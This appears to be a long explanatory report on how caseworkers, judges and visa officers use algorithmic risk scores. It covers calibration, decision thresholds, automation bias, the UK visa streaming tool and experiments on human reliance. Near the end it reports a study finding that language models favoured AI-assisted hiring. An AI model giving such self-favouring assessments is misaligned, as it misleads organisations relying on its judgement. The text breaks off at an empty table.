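# Automated categorisation and human decision-making: when reviewers rely on AI scores they do not fully understand

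## What a score, a category and a decision are

Lenders, courts, police forces, employers and public offices use software to estimate things about people that nobody can yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether police will arrest a defendant again, or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. The output is usually a number, often with a label such as "high risk". In many of these settings a person then makes the final choice, or at least has the authority to make it, and may know little about where the number came from.

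Some argue that software's advice is useful only if the reviewer understands its bias and limits and also weighs what it ignores. Another claim is that people defer to automated advice so readily that they seldom do either. Testing these claims requires precise terms, which this section introduces through the example of a fictional benefits office.

### The benefits office

The office receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, but nobody there knows which ones. Software reads each claim and gives it a *score*, a number that estimates how likely fraud is, and then marks the 100 highest-scoring claims "red". Red is a *category*, a label assigned by comparing the score with a *threshold*, the score at which the label changes. Of the 100 red claims, 30 are fraudulent.

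The *reviewer* is the caseworker who sees the label and has formal authority over what happens next. She can pay the claim, ask for a bank statement, send an investigator or stop payment. Her choice for a particular claim is the *decision*. If it departs from the software's advice, it is an *override*.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not red | 20 | 880 | 900 |
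| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 70 honest claims marked red are *false positives*, and the 20 frauds among the other 900 are *false negatives*. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, sets out two ways to turn these counts into rates, which people often confuse. The first is to calculate how many of the fraudulent claims and how many of the honest ones the software marks red. It marks 30 of the 50 frauds (a true positive rate of 60%) and 70 of the 950 honest claims (a false positive rate of 7.4%). The second is to calculate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent given its label, which is all the caseworker can see. A red claim is 30% likely to be fraudulent, and an unmarked claim about 2.2%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that the software wrongly flags only about 7% of honest claimants, even though seven in ten of the people on the caseworker's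 list are honest.

Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The software labels 910 of the 1,000 claims correctly (91%), but a rule that never marked anything red would be 95% accurate without catching anyone.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. In the chapter's notation, a score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every value r, so 30% of all claims with a score of 0.3 should turn out fraudulent. This is a property of the whole set of claims that share a score, and *Classification* warns against reading it as the probability for one individual. It also doesn't have to hold within smaller groups. If 50 of 100 red claims came from self-employed people, and 20 of those were fraudulent compared with 10 of the other 50, then "30%" would be correct for red claims as a whole but wrong for both groups.

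Real offices work similarly. British councils pay Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) oversees them. DWP's *Local Authority Insight Survey* describes a scheme, open to all councils from April 2012, in which each claim receives a risk rating that determines how much checking it gets. A later DWP model estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed. Sixteen councils piloted it in 2019, and DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) reports that 64% of the high-risk claims they reviewed led to a changed award, compared with 22% of the medium-risk ones. These figures are the same kind as the invented office's 30%, although an award can change without any fraud. The councils reviewed only high- and medium-risk claims in the pilot, so they could not count the cases the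 model had missed.

### From a prediction to a decision

A probability of fraud does not determine what action to take. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes a model's target, the outcome it predicts, from the decision-maker's goal. In its policing example, an accurate forecast of crime may simply lead to more arrests, when the goal was to reduce crime. In the benefits office, the model predicts fraud, but the goal is to pay the right people the right amount.

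The score gives only the likelihood of fraud, so the caseworker also has to judge the consequences of acting on it and how much they matter. A 30% chance of fraud may well justify asking for a bank statement, which takes an honest claimant an afternoon, but it may not justify stopping the rent money of 70 honest people to catch 30 others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) explains that moving the threshold trades false positives against false negatives, so the choice of threshold also reflects somebody's priorities.

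One case can also involve several decisions, only some of which the reviewer makes. Under the 2020 scheme, DWP selected the 400,000 highest-scoring claims nationally, and participating councils had to carry out full reviews on roughly half of their share. For most of those claims, rank determined whether anyone reviewed them. A council could decide for itself whether to review a claim again if it had already done so in the previous twelve months, and it still had to decide whether the award should change. Full reviews remained compulsory for councils in the year to March 2026, according to DWP's *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2025).

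### The two conditions

The claim that advice is useful only to a reviewer who understands it places two demands on the caseworker:

1. She understands the score's bias and limits. She knows what it predicts, how often a red claim is really fraudulent, and for which kinds of claim it goes wrong more than usual.
2. She weighs what the score ignores. This covers facts about the claim that never reached the software, and also the costs and values that no prediction of fraud contains.

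*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that human review leaves room to consider facts that the designers of a form did not anticipate. In one case it describes, the form for an American system that allocated home care included a question about whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor entered that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was literally correct, but any human reader who knew the reason would have set it aside.

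The words "only if" make these conditions necessary, but meeting them would not guarantee a good decision. The thesis is false if advice turns out to help reviewers who do not meet them. A caseworker can carry her understanding from one claim to the next, but she has to do the weighing again each time, possibly with forty more claims waiting. She could know the software's error rates well and still process the red claims without doing that weighing.

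The conditions are harder to meet the more understanding they require. Reviewers can learn that "red" means 30% from one sentence of training. They can learn that it means 40% for one group of claimants and 20% for another only if somebody has measured the rate for each group, and perhaps nobody has. The claim is therefore easier to believe if the conditions require only the first kind of understanding.

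### Two senses of "useful"

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards for calling such a combination useful. *Human augmentation* means that a person with AI advice does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

They illustrate the gap with experiments that used one design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice helped people, but the AI did better alone. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.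 On average, the 106 experiments they pooled showed augmentation but not synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI, but they excluded simple predictive models, the kind most like the benefits office's software.

The benefits office example shows why the two conditions might matter for one standard and hardly at all for the other. Suppose the office can investigate 100 claims, and an investigation always uncovers the truth. Choosing claims at random, the office would find about 5 frauds, while the caseworker, choosing by experience, would find 12. If she instead investigates every red claim, she finds 30, even if she has no idea how the software works. That is a large augmentation, but there is no synergy, because the office would also have found 30 by investigating the red list without a caseworker choosing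 any claims.

To find more than 30 frauds, she must swap some red claims for unmarked ones, but swapping at random lowers the total. Ten red claims contain 3 frauds on average, and ten unmarked claims contain about 0.2. After ten random swaps she finds about 27 frauds, more than twice her unaided result but fewer than the 30 she would find by following the list.

Now suppose she knows that ten of the red claims were marked only because the software misreads duplicate addresses, so they are no more suspicious than unmarked claims. She has also had odd telephone conversations with ten unmarked claimants, each of whom has a one-in-four chance of being fraudulent. If she investigates these ten claimants instead of the ten misread claims, she finds about 32 fraudulent claims.

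With these figures she needs both the calls and her knowledge of the address fault. If she knows about the fault but has no better claims to put in the gaps, she stays at 30. If she relies on the calls but drops red claims at random, she gets 29.5. Had the calls indicated a chance of fraud above 30%, they would have been enough without any knowledge of the software's faults, so synergy does not always require both. It does require the caseworker to have some information the software lacks, or to know something about its errors, and to act on it in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into its measurements by using the best possible combination of the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation as the benchmark, and one of them alone as the baseline.

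Augmentation without understanding worked here because the red list was much better than the caseworker at finding fraud. If the list had contained 8 frauds instead of 30, following it blindly would have reduced the number she found from 12 to 8, and she would have needed some understanding of its limits just to avoid harm.

Doing better with an AI than alone is therefore poor evidence that a person understood anything. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about experiments in which explanations of an AI's advice improved people's performance. The explanations may have improved people's reasoning, or they may just have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly.

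### Advice followed and advice rejected

Researchers tell these possibilities apart by looking at single cases. The advice can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow or reject it, which gives four possible results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names for these results that fit the benefits office well, if "red" means "this claim is fraudulent, stop the money".

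| | Caseworker follows the advice | Caseworker rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence: she stops a fraudulent red claim | Detrimental override: she pays a fraudulent red claim |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence: she stops an honest red claim | Corrective override: she pays an honest red claim |

The unmarked claims fit the same grid, with "pay" as the implied advice.

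*Appropriate reliance* is the usual name for following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as the ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart and act on the difference. Much of the literature, including *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), calls detrimental adherence *overreliance* and detrimental overriding *underreliance*.

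People can follow an AI's advice more often without getting better at telling when it is right. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

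A reviewer can agree with the software without relying on it. If the caseworker would have stopped a claim anyway, the red label did not change the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares a person's initial decision with the final one, and defines reliance only for cases in which the initial decision conflicts with the advice.

Counting the four results can still mislead, because a count treats all errors as equal. Since 70 of the 100 red claims are honest, a caseworker who overrides ten red labels at random will be right about seven times. Whether she has done well depends on how the harm of paying three fraudulent claims compares with the harm of stopping seven honest ones. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, argues that acting on a wrong answer is usually worse than rejecting a correct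 one. A health worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training and supervisors, as she did before, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument applies to the benefits office as long as the old checks survive. If the office has cut them because it now has software, a caseworker who wrongly dismisses a red label has nothing to fall back on.

The two bad cells represent opposite failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person, or when the algorithm is known to be more accurate. A warning that makes the caseworker doubt every red label, without helping her tell the right labels from the wrong ones, will lead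 her to stop fewer honest claims and pay more fraudulent ones.

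## How sorting people into categories already settles part of the decision

A 30% chance of fraud can justify one action and not another, so whether the caseworker in the benefits office should act on a red label depends on which action she is considering. Once she assigns a number to how bad each kind of mistake would be, she can calculate how likely fraud must be for an action to be worth taking.

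### The probability that justifies an action

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Acting against an honest claim costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Failing to act against a fraudulent one costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct choices cost nothing. If the caseworker acts, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the claim is honest with probability 1 − p. If she does nothing, her expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

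(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

A red claim with a 30% chance of fraud can justify a phone check without justifying a stopped payment. Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment is a loss of 9 and missing a fraud is a loss of 1. The reviewer should then stop payment only if the chance of fraud is above 90%. For the red claim, the expected loss is 6.3 if she stops payment and 0.3 if she doesn't. For the phone check, suppose that bothering an honest claimant is a loss of 1 and missing a fraud is a loss of 9. The threshold drops to 10%, and the expected loss is 0.7 if she calls and 2.7 if she doesn't.

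Only the ratio between the two numbers in each pair matters, so both pairs can describe the same office. If we rate the harm of a missed fraud as 9 in both pairs, a needless phone call rates 1 and a wrongful stop rates 81. Someone who cared more about fraud would choose other numbers, but they could justify stopping every red claim only if they thought a missed fraud was more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful stop.

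The formula also assumes that the action works. If a phone call exposes only half of the frauds, the threshold for calling rises from 10% to about 18%. The score contains no information about how often calls expose fraud. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that this problem is very common. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella plainly keeps off the rain and has no effect on the weather. But in the policy problems they analysed, choosing the best action always required some knowledge of its effects.

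### Harrell's case against classification

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, thinks that software should usually report the probability and let its users set the threshold. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) he calls classification a "premature decision". Whoever sets the threshold for red decides, knowingly or not, how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case, and does so for every user and every later action. The American weather service avoids this by giving a probability of rain, which people can act on differently depending on how much they mind carrying an umbrella or getting wet.

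Harrell argues that doctors and caseworkers often have options besides yes or no, so they don't always have to classify people. When the probability is middling, the best choice may be to gather more data. A doctor can also start a patient on a low dose and change it later. If a yes-or-no choice is unavoidable, he wants people to make it at the point of care, where they know the consequences, and not during the data analysis. In the benefits office, the bank statement and the phone call are alternatives to an immediate yes or no, and a label that reads like a verdict makes them easy to forget.

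He makes an exception for tasks in which the inputs almost determine the answer. Software that reads printed characters can output "A" or "B" because each character has one right answer, repeated attempts give nearly the same result, and the user may have no time to think about close calls. Fraud doesn't fit this exception, because two claims with identical recorded facts can turn out differently.

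He also doesn't think anyone needs a classification when the budget is fixed. A marketer who can afford to send n advertisements sorts customers by their probability of buying and picks the top n. The benefits office likewise built its red list from the 100 highest scores. His argument therefore supports using the list as a queue for investigation, but not later treating a place on it as grounds for stopping payment.

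Ranking by probability has limits too. It works best when every investigation costs the same and every fraud is equally serious. When frauds differ in size, a 20% chance of a £5,000 fraud deserves attention before a 60% chance of a £500 one. A ranking also doesn't show where to stop investigating. In a month with very little fraud, the hundredth claim on the list might have a 4% probability of fraud, which is below the threshold even for a phone call.

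### What a colour hides

The 30% for red claims is an average, which very different sets of scores can produce. Suppose that 10 of the 100 red claims score 92% and the other 90 score about 23%. If the caseworker could see the scores, she could stop payment on the 10 and telephone the other 90 claimants. If she sees only the colour, she has to treat all 100 claims alike, and at an average of 30% she would telephone every claimant.

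The unmarked claims also differ from one another. They are about 2.2% likely to be fraudulent on average, but 50 of them might score 14%, which is above the 10% threshold for a phone call. Those 50 go unmarked because the office could investigate only 100 claims, and the caseworker could easily take the missing label to mean that they need no check.

In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), Harrell points out that a prediction can change class by moving from 0.0001 below a threshold to 0.0001 above it. This causes problems for the people who build the software as well as those who use it. He simulated 400 people whose outcomes depended on both age and sex, then fitted several models and counted how many people each one classified correctly. The model that ignored sex scored best, even though he had built a strong effect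 of sex into the data. An office that chose its software by the number of people it classified correctly could therefore lose information that would have improved the underlying probabilities.

A caseworker who knows that red means 30% can compare that figure with the threshold for each action. But however well she understands the software, she can't tell which red cases scored higher than others unless somebody shows her the scores.

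### The visa-streaming tool

A category can also affect the result by determining how closely anyone looks at a case. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017).

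The tool asked a series of yes/no questions about each application. The Home Office supplied it with data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions, and updated it with intelligence and feedback from staff. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities whose applicants automatically received a red rating. For everyone else, nationality could still count towards an amber or red rating alongside other factors.

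An officer then decided whether to grant the visa. These are Bolt's figures for visit visas at the Croydon office, with the grants from January and February 2017:

| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (low risk) | 75 | 13,560 | 96% |
| Amber (medium risk) | 35 | 3,662 | 81% |
| Red (high risk) | 25 | 6,421 | 49% |

Assuming a working day of seven and a half hours, an officer had about six minutes for a green application and eighteen for a red one. Amber and red applications also went through what the Home Office called "enrichment", in which staff might verify documents, check whether the applicant had complied with the terms of earlier visits, telephone the claimed employer or interview a sponsor in the UK. Istanbul had a fourth rating, "super green", for applications that the Home Office thought needed little or no judgement,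 and more junior staff could decide those.

These differences can change results even if officers ignore the colour. Suppose there are 1,000 green and 1,000 red applications, and 50 in each group include a forged bank statement. Staff check documents only for the red applications, and the checks detect four out of five forgeries. An officer who refuses every application with a known forgery will refuse 40 red applications and no green ones. She has applied the same standard to both groups using different evidence. Knowing the tool's faults would help her with the green applications only if she had the time and authority to order more checks.

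The colours could also influence the officers directly. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, meaning that officers might look for evidence that fitted the rating and give too little weight to evidence against it. The review system gave them a further reason to agree with the rating, because doing so was less work. Managers concentrated on decisions that departed from the colour, such as a refused green application or a granted red one, and did not have to review decisions that matched it, except in general quality checks. UK Human Rights Blog notes that an officer who wanted to grant a red application had to justify this to someone more senior.

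It is harder to say how many results the colours changed. The gap between 96% and 49% doesn't show this, because a tool that predicted risk well would produce a gap even if no officer saw its ratings. Officers did not follow the colours mechanically. They granted nearly half of the red visit applications, and in the same two months Croydon granted 72% of red applications for settlement but only 62.5% of amber ones. But when Bolt's inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend those decisions.

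An accident at Croydon came close to an experiment. Someone temporarily deleted one question from the tool, and some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber. Bolt mentions this because it caused extra work, which confirms that the rating changed how much scrutiny applications received. Comparing the refusal rate for those applications with the rate for similar ones in an ordinary week would have given a much better estimate of the rating's effect on results.

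### "Only used to allocate applications"

A Home Office spokesperson defended the tool in IT Pro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*, saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In The Justice Gap's *Price and prejudice*, Cori Crider, the director of Foxglove, a non-profit that challenges governments' use of technology, argued that an applicant's queue must still matter, because someone working through the green queue with a large daily target will not review each application closely.

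In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, worked with Foxglove to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by JCWI's own barristers, sets out the main arguments. JCWI claimed that using nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and that the tool was irrational because refusals fed back into the list of suspect nationalities.

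The feedback could be strong. At Croydon's rates, 1,000 red applications would lead to about 514 refusals and 1,000 green ones to about 36. Refusals counted among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on the list. If the extra scrutiny caused even part of that gap, a nationality could stay on the list even if its visitors broke the rules no more often than others.

The Home Office's defence mattered legally because a minister had authorised officials, under an exception in the Equality Act, to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously. According to UK Human Rights Blog, this authorisation covered scrutiny but not the decision itself, so the claimants had to show that the ratings affected decisions. They cited Bolt's inspection as finding that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool", but he had written that there was a risk of this.

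No court ruled on whether sorting applications amounts to deciding them, but the claimants did get the tool withdrawn. Government lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. The suspension took effect on 7 August, and BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reported that nationality would play no part in the interim system.

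### Triage, suspicion and evidence

In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), the legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto describes such systems by asking what the software's output is for and what people do with it, not only who took the last step. Her examples come from migration and asylum.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision | Produces the result with no meaningful human involvement | Norway grants some family residence applications automatically |
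| Automated triage | Sorts cases and so determines how officials handle them | Software in the UK's scheme for resident EU citizens assigns complex cases to more senior staff |
| Automated suspicion | Flags a person for investigation | A UK tool marks planned marriages as possible shams |
| Automated evidence | Supplies a fact that officials use to decide | A face-matching result helps to end two women's refugee status in Canada |

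Palmiotto lists the streaming tool under triage but says that the categories can overlap. The tool fit two of them, because it divided up the work and its red rating also led to checks on the applicant.

She objects to officials using the word "triage" for both hospital care and immigration checks. In a hospital, triage gets the most urgent patients treated sooner. The Home Office used the word for its sham-marriage tool, although a red, or high-risk, rating put a couple under suspicion and could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days before they could marry.

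Her categories also show which protections each use calls for. Triage raises questions about discrimination. Suspicion does too, but it also affects private life, so she argues that officials need reasonable grounds that relate to the individual, just as they would without software. People should be able to see and challenge automated evidence against them. None of these protections depends on showing that the software made the final decision. EU data-protection law, by contrast, reserves its special safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing. However, the EU Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

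### When categories are worth having

An office can still have good reasons to use categories. The Home Office received about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016, and Bolt called it sensible to divide them up. If every application had received the red level of checking, applicants with simple cases would have waited much longer. Categories can also make treatment more consistent. Wang and colleagues, whose paper otherwise argues against predictive software, acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that it can be arbitrary because nobody has to state the goals behind it.

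Consistency is also the best reply to Harrell. His examples involve patients and people deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who are entitled to weigh the consequences for themselves. Benefit claimants have good reason to object if one caseworker stops payments at 60% and her colleague waits for 95%. A public office should set one threshold for everybody and take responsibility for it. But this argument justifies a category only for the action the office had in mind when it set the threshold. An office that chose 10% as the threshold for telephoning people could not use the argument to justify stopping payments to everyone on the same list.

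A written rule has the further advantage that outsiders can check it, provided that they can see it. The streaming tool was a list of yes/no questions, which is about as easy to inspect as software gets, yet the Home Office refused freedom of information requests about how it worked, as the website EachOther reported. Its replacement shows what inspection can achieve. David Neal, a later chief inspector, describes in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) how staff at first sorted applications by four stated facts:

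- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries, within the previous five years
- a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment, for the applicant or the person paying
- a planned stay of less than a month

Applicants who met at least three criteria went to junior staff as "non-complex", and the rest went to more senior staff. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities that could receive closer examination, and it later added "risk profiles" that combined nationality with other details.

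Because Neal's inspectors could read the profiles, they could find specific faults. Thirteen profiles were past their review dates. The system also sent one age group down the non-complex route, a rule the published policy did not mention, while two profiles treated being in that age group as a sign of risk. Another profile marked applicants of one nationality as complex if they applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The inspectors thought this profile was too broad and couldn't see how it would help, since it didn't require staff to make any particular check. The Home Office replied that sending the cases to a more senior officer was itself additional scrutiny.

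Under the cost formula, slowing down everyone in a group with a 6% rate of asylum claims makes sense only if one missed case is at least 16 times as bad as one needless delay. This follows the profile in treating an asylum claim as the outcome to avoid. People need to know the 6% rate to argue about that ratio, and an applicant who is told only that her case is "complex" does not know it.

Reading the rule is not enough to find the cases it misses. The streaming tool's managers had no routine check on granted green applications, which were the majority of all applications, so they were unlikely to discover mistaken green ratings. DWP's pilot had the same gap. Bolt recommended that the Home Office change its reviews to deal with confirmation bias in green cases. It could do so by giving a random sample of green applications the full checks used for red ones before officers decide them. If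 20 out of 500 sampled applications contained forged documents, the office could estimate that about 4% of all green applications contained a forgery that the checks could catch.

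## The first condition: knowing where the score is biased and unreliable

An office can check a random sample of unflagged cases to get a figure that no reviewer could work out on her own. She needs that figure and several others to understand the score's bias and limits, which is the first condition.

### What a reviewer would have to know

Software can learn only from recorded outcomes, so it often predicts a *proxy*, a measurable outcome that takes the place of the one that matters. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two American examples. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare workers choose which cases to investigate, predicts whether a child will be taken from home within two years, not whether anyone is mistreating the child. COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, predicts arrest rather than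 crime.

A proxy could mislead the benefits office too. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent on both sides of the river, but the office investigated every past claim in the north and only half of those in the south. Its records will show 5% fraud in the north and 2.5% in the south, and software trained on them will score northern claimants about twice as high. The software predicts recorded fraud well, but a caseworker who thinks it predicts actual fraud will be too suspicious of northern claimants relative to southern ones.

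One score can also combine outcomes that call for different responses. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. Police rearrested 15.0% of them, 20.3% failed to appear in court, and at least one of the two happened in 29.8% of cases. A judge who read a score of 30% as the chance of a new arrest would overestimate that chance roughly twofold. The records also lack outcomes for defendants whom courts kept in jail, because nobody could observe what they would have done if released.

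An outcome that sounds factual can still be partly a matter of opinion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that looks for plasma cells in bone marrow. The share of these cells in the marrow helps doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but experienced specialists disagree about which cells count as plasma cells. If developers settle each disagreement by majority vote, the data no longer show which cells were borderline, and an accuracy of 94% means only that the software agrees with the majority's label 94% of the time.

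The reviewer also needs to know whether the score is calibrated. Gitau reports that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that nobody can detect this from the output alone. Suppose the software gives every claim in a batch a 95% chance of being fraudulent, but only 75% of them are. A caseworker whose threshold for stopping payment is 90%, as in the earlier example, would stop payment on the whole batch. She should not have stopped any of the payments, because the actual chance of fraud was below her threshold.

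Error rates for different groups are harder to interpret, because a score can be calibrated in two groups and still put far more honest people under suspicion in one of them. Here are 100 claims from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored 60% | 50 (30 fraudulent, 20 honest) | 10 (6 fraudulent, 4 honest) |
| Claims scored 10% | 50 (5 fraudulent, 45 honest) | 90 (9 fraudulent, 81 honest) |
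| Honest claimants scored 60% | 20 of 65 (31%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

An honest member of group A is more than six times as likely to get the high score. But the caseworker should not discount a 60% score for group A, because it is correct. If the office finds the burden on honest people in group A unacceptable, it can raise the threshold or make the check less intrusive. But she had good reason to read a red label differently for self-employed claimants when it meant 40% for them and 20% for everyone else. If she is warned only that the software is "biased against" a group, she can't tell which of these problems it has.

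Scores can also be uncertain, which matters most near a threshold. Gitau imagines a cell that the software rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else, although the screen may show only "plasma cell". Uncertainty can also come from having few cases. If 3 of 10 similar past claims were fraudulent, the estimate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be between about 11% and 60%. If 300 of 1,000 were fraudulent, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%. The caseworker sees "30%" both times. If a home visit is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 25%, she can be fairly sure that the claim backed by 1,000 cases justifies one, but she is close to guessing about the claim backed by 10.

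Finally, the population may have changed since the developers trained or tested the software. Suppose a new application form deters half of the benefits office's fraudsters, leaving 25 fraudulent claims among 1,000. The software still marks 60% of fraudulent claims and 7.4% of honest ones red, which comes to 15 fraudulent claims and about 72 honest ones. The chance that a red claim is fraudulent has fallen from 30% to 17%, although the software has not changed. Green and Chen's records covered arrests from 1990 to 2009, so a court that adopted their score today would need recent outcomes to check whether the score's percentages still held.

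### Inner workings or a record of errors

A caseworker could learn nearly all of this without knowing how the software calculates its scores. She would need a definition of the outcome and a record of past scores and results, broken down by group and kept up to date. Official policies often require more. Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, seven of which called for "meaningful" oversight. One requirement he draws from those seven is that the overseer understands how the algorithm operates and makes decisions.

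Knowing a system's track record is usually more useful than understanding how it works. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The city's police chief has said that the system is incorrect 96% of the time. An officer who knew only that figure would know that a match alone is no reason to arrest anybody, while one who understood the mathematics of face matching but not the error rate might not.

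Knowing how the software was designed can mislead people, many of whom would be reassured to learn that a score ignores race. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites research on college admissions in which including race could make the process both fairer and more efficient, and he concludes that it is hard to predict what will bias a result. Gitau makes a similar point about images that highlight what a model relied on, which don't show the doctor how far to trust its answer.

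A reviewer who knows which inputs the score uses can avoid counting them twice. If the score already includes a defendant's previous convictions, a judge who raises the score because of those convictions penalises the defendant again for the same facts.

Such facts are also useful where no record exists. An average can hide failure in a small group until somebody thinks to measure that group separately. Gitau's example is a rare form of plasma cell, found mostly in aggressive disease, that software could misclassify with little effect on its overall accuracy. A developer who knew that the training images contained few of these cells could warn doctors before the software was used on any patients. The caseworker who knew that her software misread duplicate addresses had the same kind of specific knowledge, which she could use without understanding the rest of the program.

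So the first condition should require reviewers to have the definition of the outcome, a list of inputs, the record of errors and any known faults. Somebody else has to supply most of this information, because a caseworker sees few claims from any one group and never learns the truth about most of the claims that nobody investigates.

If the software is a chatbot, reviewers cannot rely on its own account of where its scores are biased or unreliable. *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring bias in language models, found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It advises organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to use AI in recruitment.

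### How well people judge a score they have used

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the best-known experiments on what people learn about a score from using it. The earlier study, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Of the participants, 304 also saw a software estimate of the same risk.

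They earned more for better estimates. The reward for each was

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Somebody who predicted 30% earned 0.91 if the defendant kept the terms and 0.51 if he didn't. Under this formula people do best, on average, by giving their honest estimate.

People without the score earned an average of 0.756, people with it earned 0.786, and the software alone would have earned 0.807. Afterwards, participants rated their own confidence and the software's accuracy and fairness. More confident participants had done worse. Participants' ratings of the software's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and their ratings of its fairness did not correspond to the gap between its false positive rates for black and white defendants. They were better at reporting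 how much the score had influenced them.

The participants in this experiment had little information from which to judge the software's reliability. They all used the same software, and its average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 only because each person saw a different set of 25 defendants. They made their predictions without finding out what those defendants went on to do, so even a perfectly rational participant could hardly have guessed whether her set was easy. The experiment is good evidence that people don't learn how reliable a score is just by using it, but it did not test whether they could use a record of its errors if given one.

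This kind of bias is hard for a reviewer to see. For example, the score was well calibrated, but its false positive rate was higher for black defendants than for white ones. The participants then added a disparity of their own. When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, they moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white ones. They also went above the score in 30.0% of predictions about black defendants, compared with 22.0% for white ones.

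Green and Chen found no significant link between race itself and these departures from the score once they accounted for other facts about the defendant. People went above the score for defendants with previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, even though the score had already counted these. All three were more common among the black defendants.

Their second experiment gave people better chances to learn. It had 1,156 participants who judged defendants and 732 who judged whether borrowers would repay loans, with 40 cases each. Some saw only the profile, and others also saw the score. A third group made a prediction first, then saw the score and could revise it, while another learned the true outcome after every case. Two further groups got an explanation of the score or a form already filled in with it. These are the average rewards for the conditions that differed most:

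| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
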